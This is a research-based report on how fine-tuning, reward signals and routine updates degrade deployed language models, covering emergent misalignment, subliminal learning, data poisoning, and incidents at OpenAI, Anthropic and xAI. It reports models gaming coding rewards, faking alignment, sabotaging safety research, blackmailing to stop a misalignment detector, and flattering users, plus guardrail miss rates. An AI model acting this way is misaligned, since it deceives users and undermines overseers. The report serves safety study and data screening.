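The damage varies considerably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by only 6.51 per cent in models of the standard design. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially in two models, though less than training on harmful data did. A modified training method preserved refusals much better and achieved competitive mathematics scores.

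### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Besides making a model stop refusing harmful requests, fine-tuning can make it give harmful answers that no one asked for. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first case of this effect, known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

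*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that the team used. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second control contained the same flawed code, the code alone could not explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write flawed code. Without that reason, the answers fit an assistant with bad intentions, and training may strengthen that character as well as the coding habit.

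*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, supports this explanation with evidence of "persona" features inside the model. Training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects also produced the effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and reviewers are less likely to notice it.

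A contractor who writes careless code could deliver something close to a dataset of insecure code, which nobody would knowingly approve for an ordinary assistant. An approver who only checked that the programs ran would find nothing wrong. The approver could detect the problem by repeatedly asking the old and new models ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that its team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. At 6 per cent, a single answer will probably look fine, but 50 independent answers have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad one.

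### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports misalignment in all nine of the smaller models its team tested, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. That team trained on bad advice instead of insecure code, so the dataset seems to matter at least as much as model size.

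Other researchers doubt that a single misalignment rate is very informative. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that reported rates depend on a small set of questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold the researchers set. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data.

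The share of bad examples also matters. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared in their tests once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. In the vendor's batch of 52,000 examples, 250 bad ones would be about 0.5 per cent, far below either figure. A few careless answers therefore probably won't make a model broadly misaligned, but poisoned examples can plant a backdoor at much lower shares.

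Stopping the training earlier may help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. At the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, they had learned 93 per cent of it on average. However, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the trained behaviour increases together inside and outside the trained subject, along a predictable line, and that shorter training reduces the spread to other subjects mainly by weakening what the model learns.

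The two findings may be compatible, because Mukherjee and colleagues' line is roughly straight only on a probit scale, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. Suppose, for illustration, that the line has a slope of 1, and a model shows the trained behaviour 99 per cent of the time and misbehaves elsewhere 20 per cent of the time. If shorter training lowers the first figure to 93 per cent, the second falls to about 4.5 per cent. A small loss on the task could therefore remove most of the side effect. Mukherjee and colleagues also reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour by fine-tuning only the model's later layers, and the model still learned the trained behaviour well.

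### Repairs that may be incomplete

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code brought GPT-4o's misalignment score down to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5 per cent. But when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length, most of the apparent rapid recovery in their experiments disappeared. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that harmless training only partly restored alignment in a model that handles images as well as text.

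Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can seem repaired and still misbehave in situations that resemble its training. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompt also asked for the answer in a coding format. In the educational control, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the prompts resembled the educational requests.

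Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After 10,000 helpful examples, GPT-4o's rate on the coding-format prompts fell to 0.41 per cent, compared with zero for a model never trained on the insecure code. That would be acceptable for many uses, but a developer would detect the remaining risk only by testing with prompts that resemble the training data.

### Harmless facts that add up

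A reviewer can recognize insecure code or bad medical advice as faulty, but in December 2025 Betley and colleagues described a dataset in which each example was harmless. It contained 90 answers to personal questions, such as a favourite composer, that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this dataset and 3,000 ordinary examples. They report that the model gave Hitler's name in 31 per cent of its replies to "What is your name?" and gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of the standard test questions. Both effects appeared only when a question used the same format as the 90 answers.

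Someone who approved the examples one at a time would have seen only harmless personal details, such as a liking for Wagner. Asking the model its name in the format of the training data would have revealed the problem.

That dataset was built for an experiment, and a company is unlikely to assemble one like it by accident. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used material closer to what a business might buy. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 answers about subjects such as economics, music and workplace policy. Apart from one deliberately false set about food safety, the answers were factually defensible, and they passed moderation.

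Training a model on 200 economics answers, written in dry academic prose with a right-wing slant, moved it to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday tastes. When asked open questions about what it thought of various groups of people, it gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time, up from zero before training. With a dataset of 100 answers about music, in the voice of a conservative country fan, the figure was 51 per cent. Training on left-wing economics answers moved the model to the left and made it more open to political violence.

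Part of this may be a general loss of restraint. On leading questions designed to draw out hard-left views, the model with right-wing training scored 0.31 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the original model. A purely ideological shift to the right should not have raised that score. But the ideological shift also appears to be real, because the economics models moved in the expected directions on a multiple-choice test that needed no AI judge.

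A manager who approved the workplace dataset would have seen 50 polished answers on hiring and performance reviews. Scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a capability test would have missed the change, but open questions about subjects outside the training data would have shown it. Graham and colleagues also got an early hint of the change without any fine-tuning. When they put five training examples in the original model's prompt, its answers moved in the same direction, though less far.

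### Cheating on approved training tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model can produce its own bad examples as it works through a training environment, which is a set of tasks with automatic checks. For instance, it may write code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Getting the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat in this way on coding environments began to misbehave elsewhere. The research drew on Anthropic's production training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. The developer had approved the environments and wanted the model to score well on them, so the rising scores would have looked like success.

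Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about possible ways to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end, and misalignment rose as the cheating began. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

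One of the researchers' tests would have revealed the wider harm. It places the model in a fictional company that is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and gives the model information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. Checking the model's solutions against correct tests it had not seen could also have warned a developer earlier.

Two remedies worked in the replication. One was to repair the environments so that cheating no longer earned a reward. The other was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats but doesn't learn to associate cheating with being a bad assistant. Misalignment then stayed close to the level in models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found inoculation the most reliable of the mitigations they tried.

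Inoculation does not always work. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. In related experiments without reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when a later prompt resembled the one used in training. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning.

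Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the harm by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking and held to that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Interviewing the model about its beliefs would therefore have given the approver false confidence.

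Sometimes the effects of fine-tuning spread less widely. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Subliminal learning is the hardest of these effects for an approver to foresee. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

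1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student model on those requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait.

The researchers also filter out any answer that refers to the trait. The student still tends to acquire it, and the same happens when the teacher produces computer code or written reasoning. Most experiments use harmless preferences for animals, but Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student.

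In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how a student model can pick up a love of cats from numbers written by a teacher model. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in a particular direction, on average, whatever it is writing about, and this slightly changes which numbers it chooses. A student from the same base model can imitate those choices most easily by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also represents a love of cats in that model. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared. A different base model represents the same concept with a different direction, so training it on the numbers does much less to instill a love of cats.

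A rival account, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), likens the teacher to a random network that turns its bias into arbitrary patterns. Only a student with nearly the same starting weights could recover the bias from those patterns. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments.

A teacher with a different base model may not always be safe, although both accounts imply that it is. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on numbers from teachers biased towards an animal, and compared each with students of unbiased teachers. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-weight model, 97 per cent of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When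 the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, only 19 per cent did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points. A few of those students still changed much more, by up to 61.1 points.

Tang and colleagues' results also complicate the explanations. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only their frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in these models, but only 5 to 36 per cent remained in a larger family of models. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only when they trained a small set of added weights, whereas Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights.

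Using a different base model is therefore still a useful precaution, but not a guarantee. Training a new version of a model on text from an older version is probably the riskiest common practice, because the two are closely related. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through several generations of models and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

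The approver of such a fine-tune would have seen lists of numbers, or working code, with no mention of the trait. Asking the student about the trait before and after training would have revealed it, but only if the approver knew what to ask. The teacher shows the trait more openly, so a developer could test the teacher broadly first, then give the student any test the teacher failed. The teacher's results would still only roughly predict what the student picks up. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, two sets of teachers had about the same preference for bears, but one set passed on much less of it because its own training documents had mentioned bears at the beginning instead of the end.

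## Routine updates to deployed models

Most of the models in those experiments were never deployed. But companies that run AI services keep changing models that people already use, so one mistaken change can reach millions of users in a day.

### What an update can change

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and other software besides the model affects each answer:

1. A program adds the system prompt and the earlier conversation to the user's message.
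2. A router sends the combined text to one of many servers.
3. The server uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token.
4. Serving code picks a token, and the server repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answer is complete.

The provider can update any part of a deployed system. Changing the weights requires more training, and engineers may also alter the reward signals, the scores that reinforcement learning uses to make some answers more likely and others less. Editing the system prompt needs no training and can change a model's behaviour quickly, as the programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025). A signature on the checkpoint covers only the weights, so it remains valid if the provider changes the prompt, the router or the serving code.

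Users usually have no say in these changes. ChatGPT users get whatever OpenAI is running that day, unlike people who download a model such as Apertus, who keep the same weights until they choose to replace them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in about a year. OpenAI did not announce the last of them in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A user on the company's forum asked for a log of changes and a way to defer or decline them, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*.

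The provider also decides when to retire a version. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that some users objected in November 2026 because they thought the replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse. But central control also lets a provider withdraw a bad update for everyone at once.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models give answers that win people's approval instead of better answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

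OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The programmer Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

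An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a risky business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 10 per cent of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If feedback makes up 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, although the candid answer's lead on the primary signal has not changed.

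Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are tests without live users, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

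None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it did not yet use that work in its launch decisions.

The A/B test was not a reliable check for flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If flattery earns more thumbs-ups, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, which then raises its score in the A/B test.

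Experienced staff also chatted with the model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these doubts, but launched it because the users in the A/B test had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

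The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours.

Neither account suggests that anyone exceeded their permissions or skipped a required step. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the update was harmful by the company's own standards.

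OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It planned an optional early-testing phase for users and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It did not publish the A/B results or say how many testers had doubts, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the testers' warning was.

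### Anthropic's three faults, August and September 2025

A hosted model can also get worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude.

The first began on 5 August, when a router started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set these up for a forthcoming version that could take in 1 million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at only 0.18 per cent of requests.

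The second fault, introduced on 25 August, was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third came from an improvement to the code that picks tokens. To save time, this code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it miss the top one. For example, if "Paris" had a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, the code might have chosen "Lyon". A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the problem it was meant to address.

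Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests probably also made detection harder. If a misrouted request scored 20 points lower on a 100-point test, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the average by 0.16 points, which is too little to notice. Misrouting 16 per cent would lower it by 3.2 points, which a large test could detect, but only if its questions went through the same router as customers' messages. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

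Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped it isolate the bugs.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual parts of the code. A unit test comparing the approximate method with an exact one might have exposed the third fault. It could also have passed, because the bug appeared only some of the time, depending on what other operations the server was running. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method,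 which was slightly slower.

### Grok, July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that feeds into the Grok bot on X. According to the company, the update unexpectedly added old instructions to those the bot was following. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting. xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

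xAI ran experiments on the instructions to find out which ones had caused the posts. It blamed a line saying that Grok was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, along with others telling it to follow the tone of a post and reply like a human. As a result, Grok tended to echo extremist posts when it should have refused. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

The company said it normally tests both the model and the complete bot, including the system prompt, before a release. It did not say whether it repeated those tests after this code update. Testing the updated bot on a few hostile posts might well have revealed the problem.

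The July update was probably approved. After Grok's "white genocide" posts in May, xAI said an employee had circumvented its review process, but it made no such claim in July.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete, however. Over the 4 July weekend, it had openly told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. This closely resembles one of the old lines that xAI later blamed. If the newer instruction contributed, part of the cause was a deliberate policy. Outsiders cannot settle the question without repeating xAI's experiments on the same code.

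On the day xAI published its explanation, Tesla announced an update that would add Grok to some of its cars, according to Lawler, an editor at The Verge. If the cars and the X bot shared a model, a fault in that model could affect the cars, though a fault in the bot's code would not necessarily do so.

### Claude Code and the goblins, 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on three changes to Claude Code. Customers had been complaining for weeks. An executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

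On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. It told users about the change and let them switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April after further complaints. The approvers had measured the loss of quality and accepted it, so this was closer to a policy decision that turned out badly than to a harmful approved change.

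The second change was a clearer case. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had done things.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The company later had two of its models review the code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it.

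On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. The company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) describes a user who had linked several kinds of error to the prompt, including its instruction to be brief, and got better results with a workaround.

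Changes to reward signals can be harder to undo. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI eventually traced the increase to a reward signal for "Nerdy", an optional personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, that signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned these creatures.

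The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The habit still spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. Text written by the models then went into later fine-tuning data, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins often.

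The mentions of goblins were mostly harmless and easy to find by searching for the word. A reward signal that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice could cause such advice to spread in the same way, and the problem would be much harder to trace.

### The cases compared

The companies did not name the people who approved these changes. They did not always say which check was missing, so some entries in that column are tests that could plausibly have caught the fault.

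| What changed | Who approved it | Checks that ran | Missing check | How people found it | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's training, April 2025 | OpenAI, despite testers' doubts | Offline and safety evaluations, A/B test, expert testing | Sycophancy test | Early use and feedback | 3 days to a prompt edit, about 5 to full rollback |
| Claude's routing, August 2025 | Anthropic | Benchmarks and safety evaluations | Quality tests through the live router | User reports | 30 days |
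| Claude's TPU setting, August 2025 | Anthropic | Benchmarks and safety evaluations | Test for out-of-place characters | User reports | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model |
| Claude's token selection, August 2025 | Anthropic | Benchmarks and safety evaluations | Comparison with the exact method | User reports | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | Presumably xAI | Usual tests of model and bot, perhaps not repeated | Test of the bot after the code update | Public posts on X | 16 hours |
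| Claude Code's reasoning effort, March 2026 | Anthropic, expecting slightly worse results | Internal evaluations | Trial of which trade-off users preferred | User complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code's reasoning history, March 2026 | Anthropic, after code review | Automated tests and staff use | Test of sessions resumed after an hour | User reports | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limits, April 2026 | Anthropic, after weeks of testing | A limited set of evaluations | Broader evaluations | User reports, then line-by-line tests | 4 days |
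| ChatGPT's Nerdy reward, by November 2025 | OpenAI | Not stated | Test for spread beyond Nerdy | Users and staff | About 4 months, with GPT-5.5 still affected |

In every case, people noticed the harm after release. Companies rarely publish reports on updates that their tests stopped, so these cases don't show that testing before release is useless. The Grok update, which led to public and shocking posts, was reversed fastest. The CrowdStrike crash was also hard to miss.

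### A missing test and an overruled warning

When Anthropic approved the change to Claude Code's reasoning history, it apparently had no sign of the bug. The remedy is to add the missing test, which would cover sessions that a user resumes after an hour. With GPT-4o, OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, but it also overruled a warning from its testers. Adding a test would not by itself keep approvers from overruling warnings, because they could overrule the test's result too.

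The two failures were related. OpenAI had to weigh a vague impression that something was off against favourable numbers. A score showing that GPT-4o had become much more sycophantic would have been harder to dismiss.

Testers may have similar doubts about many updates that turn out fine, so OpenAI's mistake in not listening may be easier to see in hindsight than it was at the time. Suppose 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty ones and 30 per cent of the rest. An update that makes testers uneasy then has about a 9.5 per cent chance of having a serious fault. Launching it would still be reasonable unless a bad launch does more than about ten times as much harm as a delay, which it easily could with 500 million weekly users.

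A good A/B result should lower that 9.5 per cent only if faulty updates are less likely than sound ones to produce it. Sycophantic updates may be more likely to produce it, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. The A/B test would have been better evidence against a fault that annoyed users, such as slow or broken answers, but it was a poor reason to overrule testers who were worried about the model's tone.

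OpenAI has since held back at least one model over safety concerns. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It had planned to launch the model in October, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But a new flagship model gets far more scrutiny than a routine update, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a few testers had vague doubts about a minor change.

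## Checking the content of training data

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI mostly learned about their faulty updates from users. A developer that buys training data can look for problems earlier with a content check, in which it examines the examples before training on them.

Suppose again that a vendor delivers 52,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 250 are bad. A content check has to find the bad examples, about one in 200, ideally without discarding many of the other 51,750.

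### Reading a random sample

The simplest check is for a person to read some examples chosen at random. If *k* of the *N* items in a dataset are bad, the chance that *n* random draws include at least one bad item is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

In the vendor's batch, *k*/*N* is 0.0048, so about 620 draws give a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the *k* examples. At a minute per example, checking the sample takes roughly ten hours.

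Reading a sample of pretraining data is unlikely to reveal a small number of poisoned documents. The largest dataset that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 260 billion tokens, which is about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. If 250 of those were bad, someone who read 10,000 documents would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A 95 per cent chance would require reading about 3.1 million documents, which would take about 26 years of full-time work at one minute per document. Banerjee and Aarne warn that sampling and manual inspection become less useful as datasets grow, if the number of documents an attacker needs stays the same.

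These figures hold only if the reader recognizes every bad example. If the reader recognizes only 5 per cent of them, the chance of success from 620 draws falls from 95 to about 14 per cent. Restoring the chance to 95 per cent would take about 12,500 draws, almost a quarter of the batch. If the bad examples are lists of numbers like those in the subliminal learning experiments, the reader may recognize none of them, even after reading the whole batch.

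Readers also flag good examples by mistake. The last column of the table assumes that they do so 1 per cent of the time.

| Dataset with 250 bad items | Bad items the reader recognizes | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 million documents | 100% | 3.1 million | 31,000 |
| 52,000 examples | 100% | 620 | 6 |
| 52,000 examples | 5% | 12,500 | 120 |

In each case, the reader would correctly flag about three bad items on average. Three real problems are easy to investigate among nine flags but not among more than 120, especially if the people who review the flags are no better than the first reader at recognizing bad examples.

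A clean sample is also limited evidence that the whole batch is clean. If a reviewer who misses nothing finds no bad examples in a sample of 620, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 0.5 per cent of the batch is bad. The batch could still contain more than 200 bad examples, and Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor with 100.

### Rules and word counts

Automated filters can check every example. The simplest are fixed rules that reject an example if it is too long, repeats itself or contains a forbidden phrase. Rules need little enough computation to run on pretraining data, and they work well on faults that leave a recognizable string of text. A search for repeated phrases might have found the leftover instructions in the image captions that Apertus learned to repeat.

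A word-frequency filter divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a trusted dataset of similar size, then flags examples that contain words with unusually high ratios. For example, if "the" appears 400,000 times in the suspect dataset and 390,000 times in the trusted one, its ratio is about 1.03. A made-up trigger word that appears 250 times in the suspect dataset and never in the trusted one would have a ratio of 250, if the filter counts zero as one to avoid dividing by zero. The filter can therefore flag examples containing the trigger word without a list of forbidden phrases.

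*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on a dataset from earlier research that used a made-up word as its backdoor trigger. The filter flagged all of the poisoned examples and none of the others. On a clean dataset, it wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of examples.

### Classifiers and AI judges

A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a new example is to be bad. The developer sets a threshold above which examples are flagged. Lowering it catches more bad examples but also flags more good ones. The developer can also give a language model written instructions for judging each example. This needs no labelled examples, but it costs more to run than a classifier.

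In Draganov and colleagues' basic judge, a language model read 1,000 examples and listed any suspicious themes, then went through the dataset and removed examples that matched them. The researchers also tried versions of both filters that had information about the attack. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each filter caught, followed by the share of other examples it wrongly flagged.

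| Test data | What the filter was told | Word frequency | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dataset | Nothing | None to catch / 3.6% | None to catch / 7.8% |
| Backdoor with a made-up word | Nothing | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |
| Answers matching Hitler's biography | The attack | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes | The attack | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Two sets of covertly encoded answers | The attack and its code | Not tested | 100% / 0% |

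The 6 per cent figure understates the judge's accuracy, because the flags counted as wrong were on examples that had no trigger but did contain misaligned answers. The perfect scores in the lower rows overstate how useful the judge would be, since a developer that already knew the attack and its code would hardly need to search for it.

Even a 6 per cent error rate produces many false alarms when bad examples are rare. In the vendor's batch, a judge that caught all 250 bad examples and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the rest would flag about 3,355, of which only 7.5 per cent would be bad. The judge would still be useful, because people would have to read 3,355 examples instead of 52,000. The developer could also discard everything the judge flagged and lose 6 per cent of the good data it had paid for.

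Real screening tools did much worse on poisoned data for agents. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned traces through four guardrail models that other developers had trained to detect unsafe content. The table again shows the share of poisoned traces caught, then the share of clean traces wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Web agent's data | Tool-using agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% |
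| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged more than half of the tool-using agent's clean traces because they were customer-service records, full of addresses and credit card numbers. In a dataset of 100 poisoned and 4,000 clean traces, it would flag about 8 of the poisoned traces and 2,072 of the clean ones, so a developer would find more poisoned traces by reviewing the same number chosen at random.

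When the poison came from planted instructions instead, AprielGuard caught 69.3 per cent of the web agent's poisoned traces and flagged no clean ones. That would still leave more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned traces in the data. The best detection rate on the tool-using agent's data was 20.8 per cent, which would leave 158 of 200. Earlier tests had planted working backdoors with fewer poisoned traces than this. In this second experiment, a flag counted only if it pointed to the right step in the trace, so the models may have detected slightly more poisoned traces than were counted.

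These guardrails were general-purpose products, and a screen built for agents' traces might do better. Screening traces is hard, though, because sending data to an outside server may be what the user asked for. A judge has to compare the action with the whole conversation to tell whether it is wrong.

### Unusual examples

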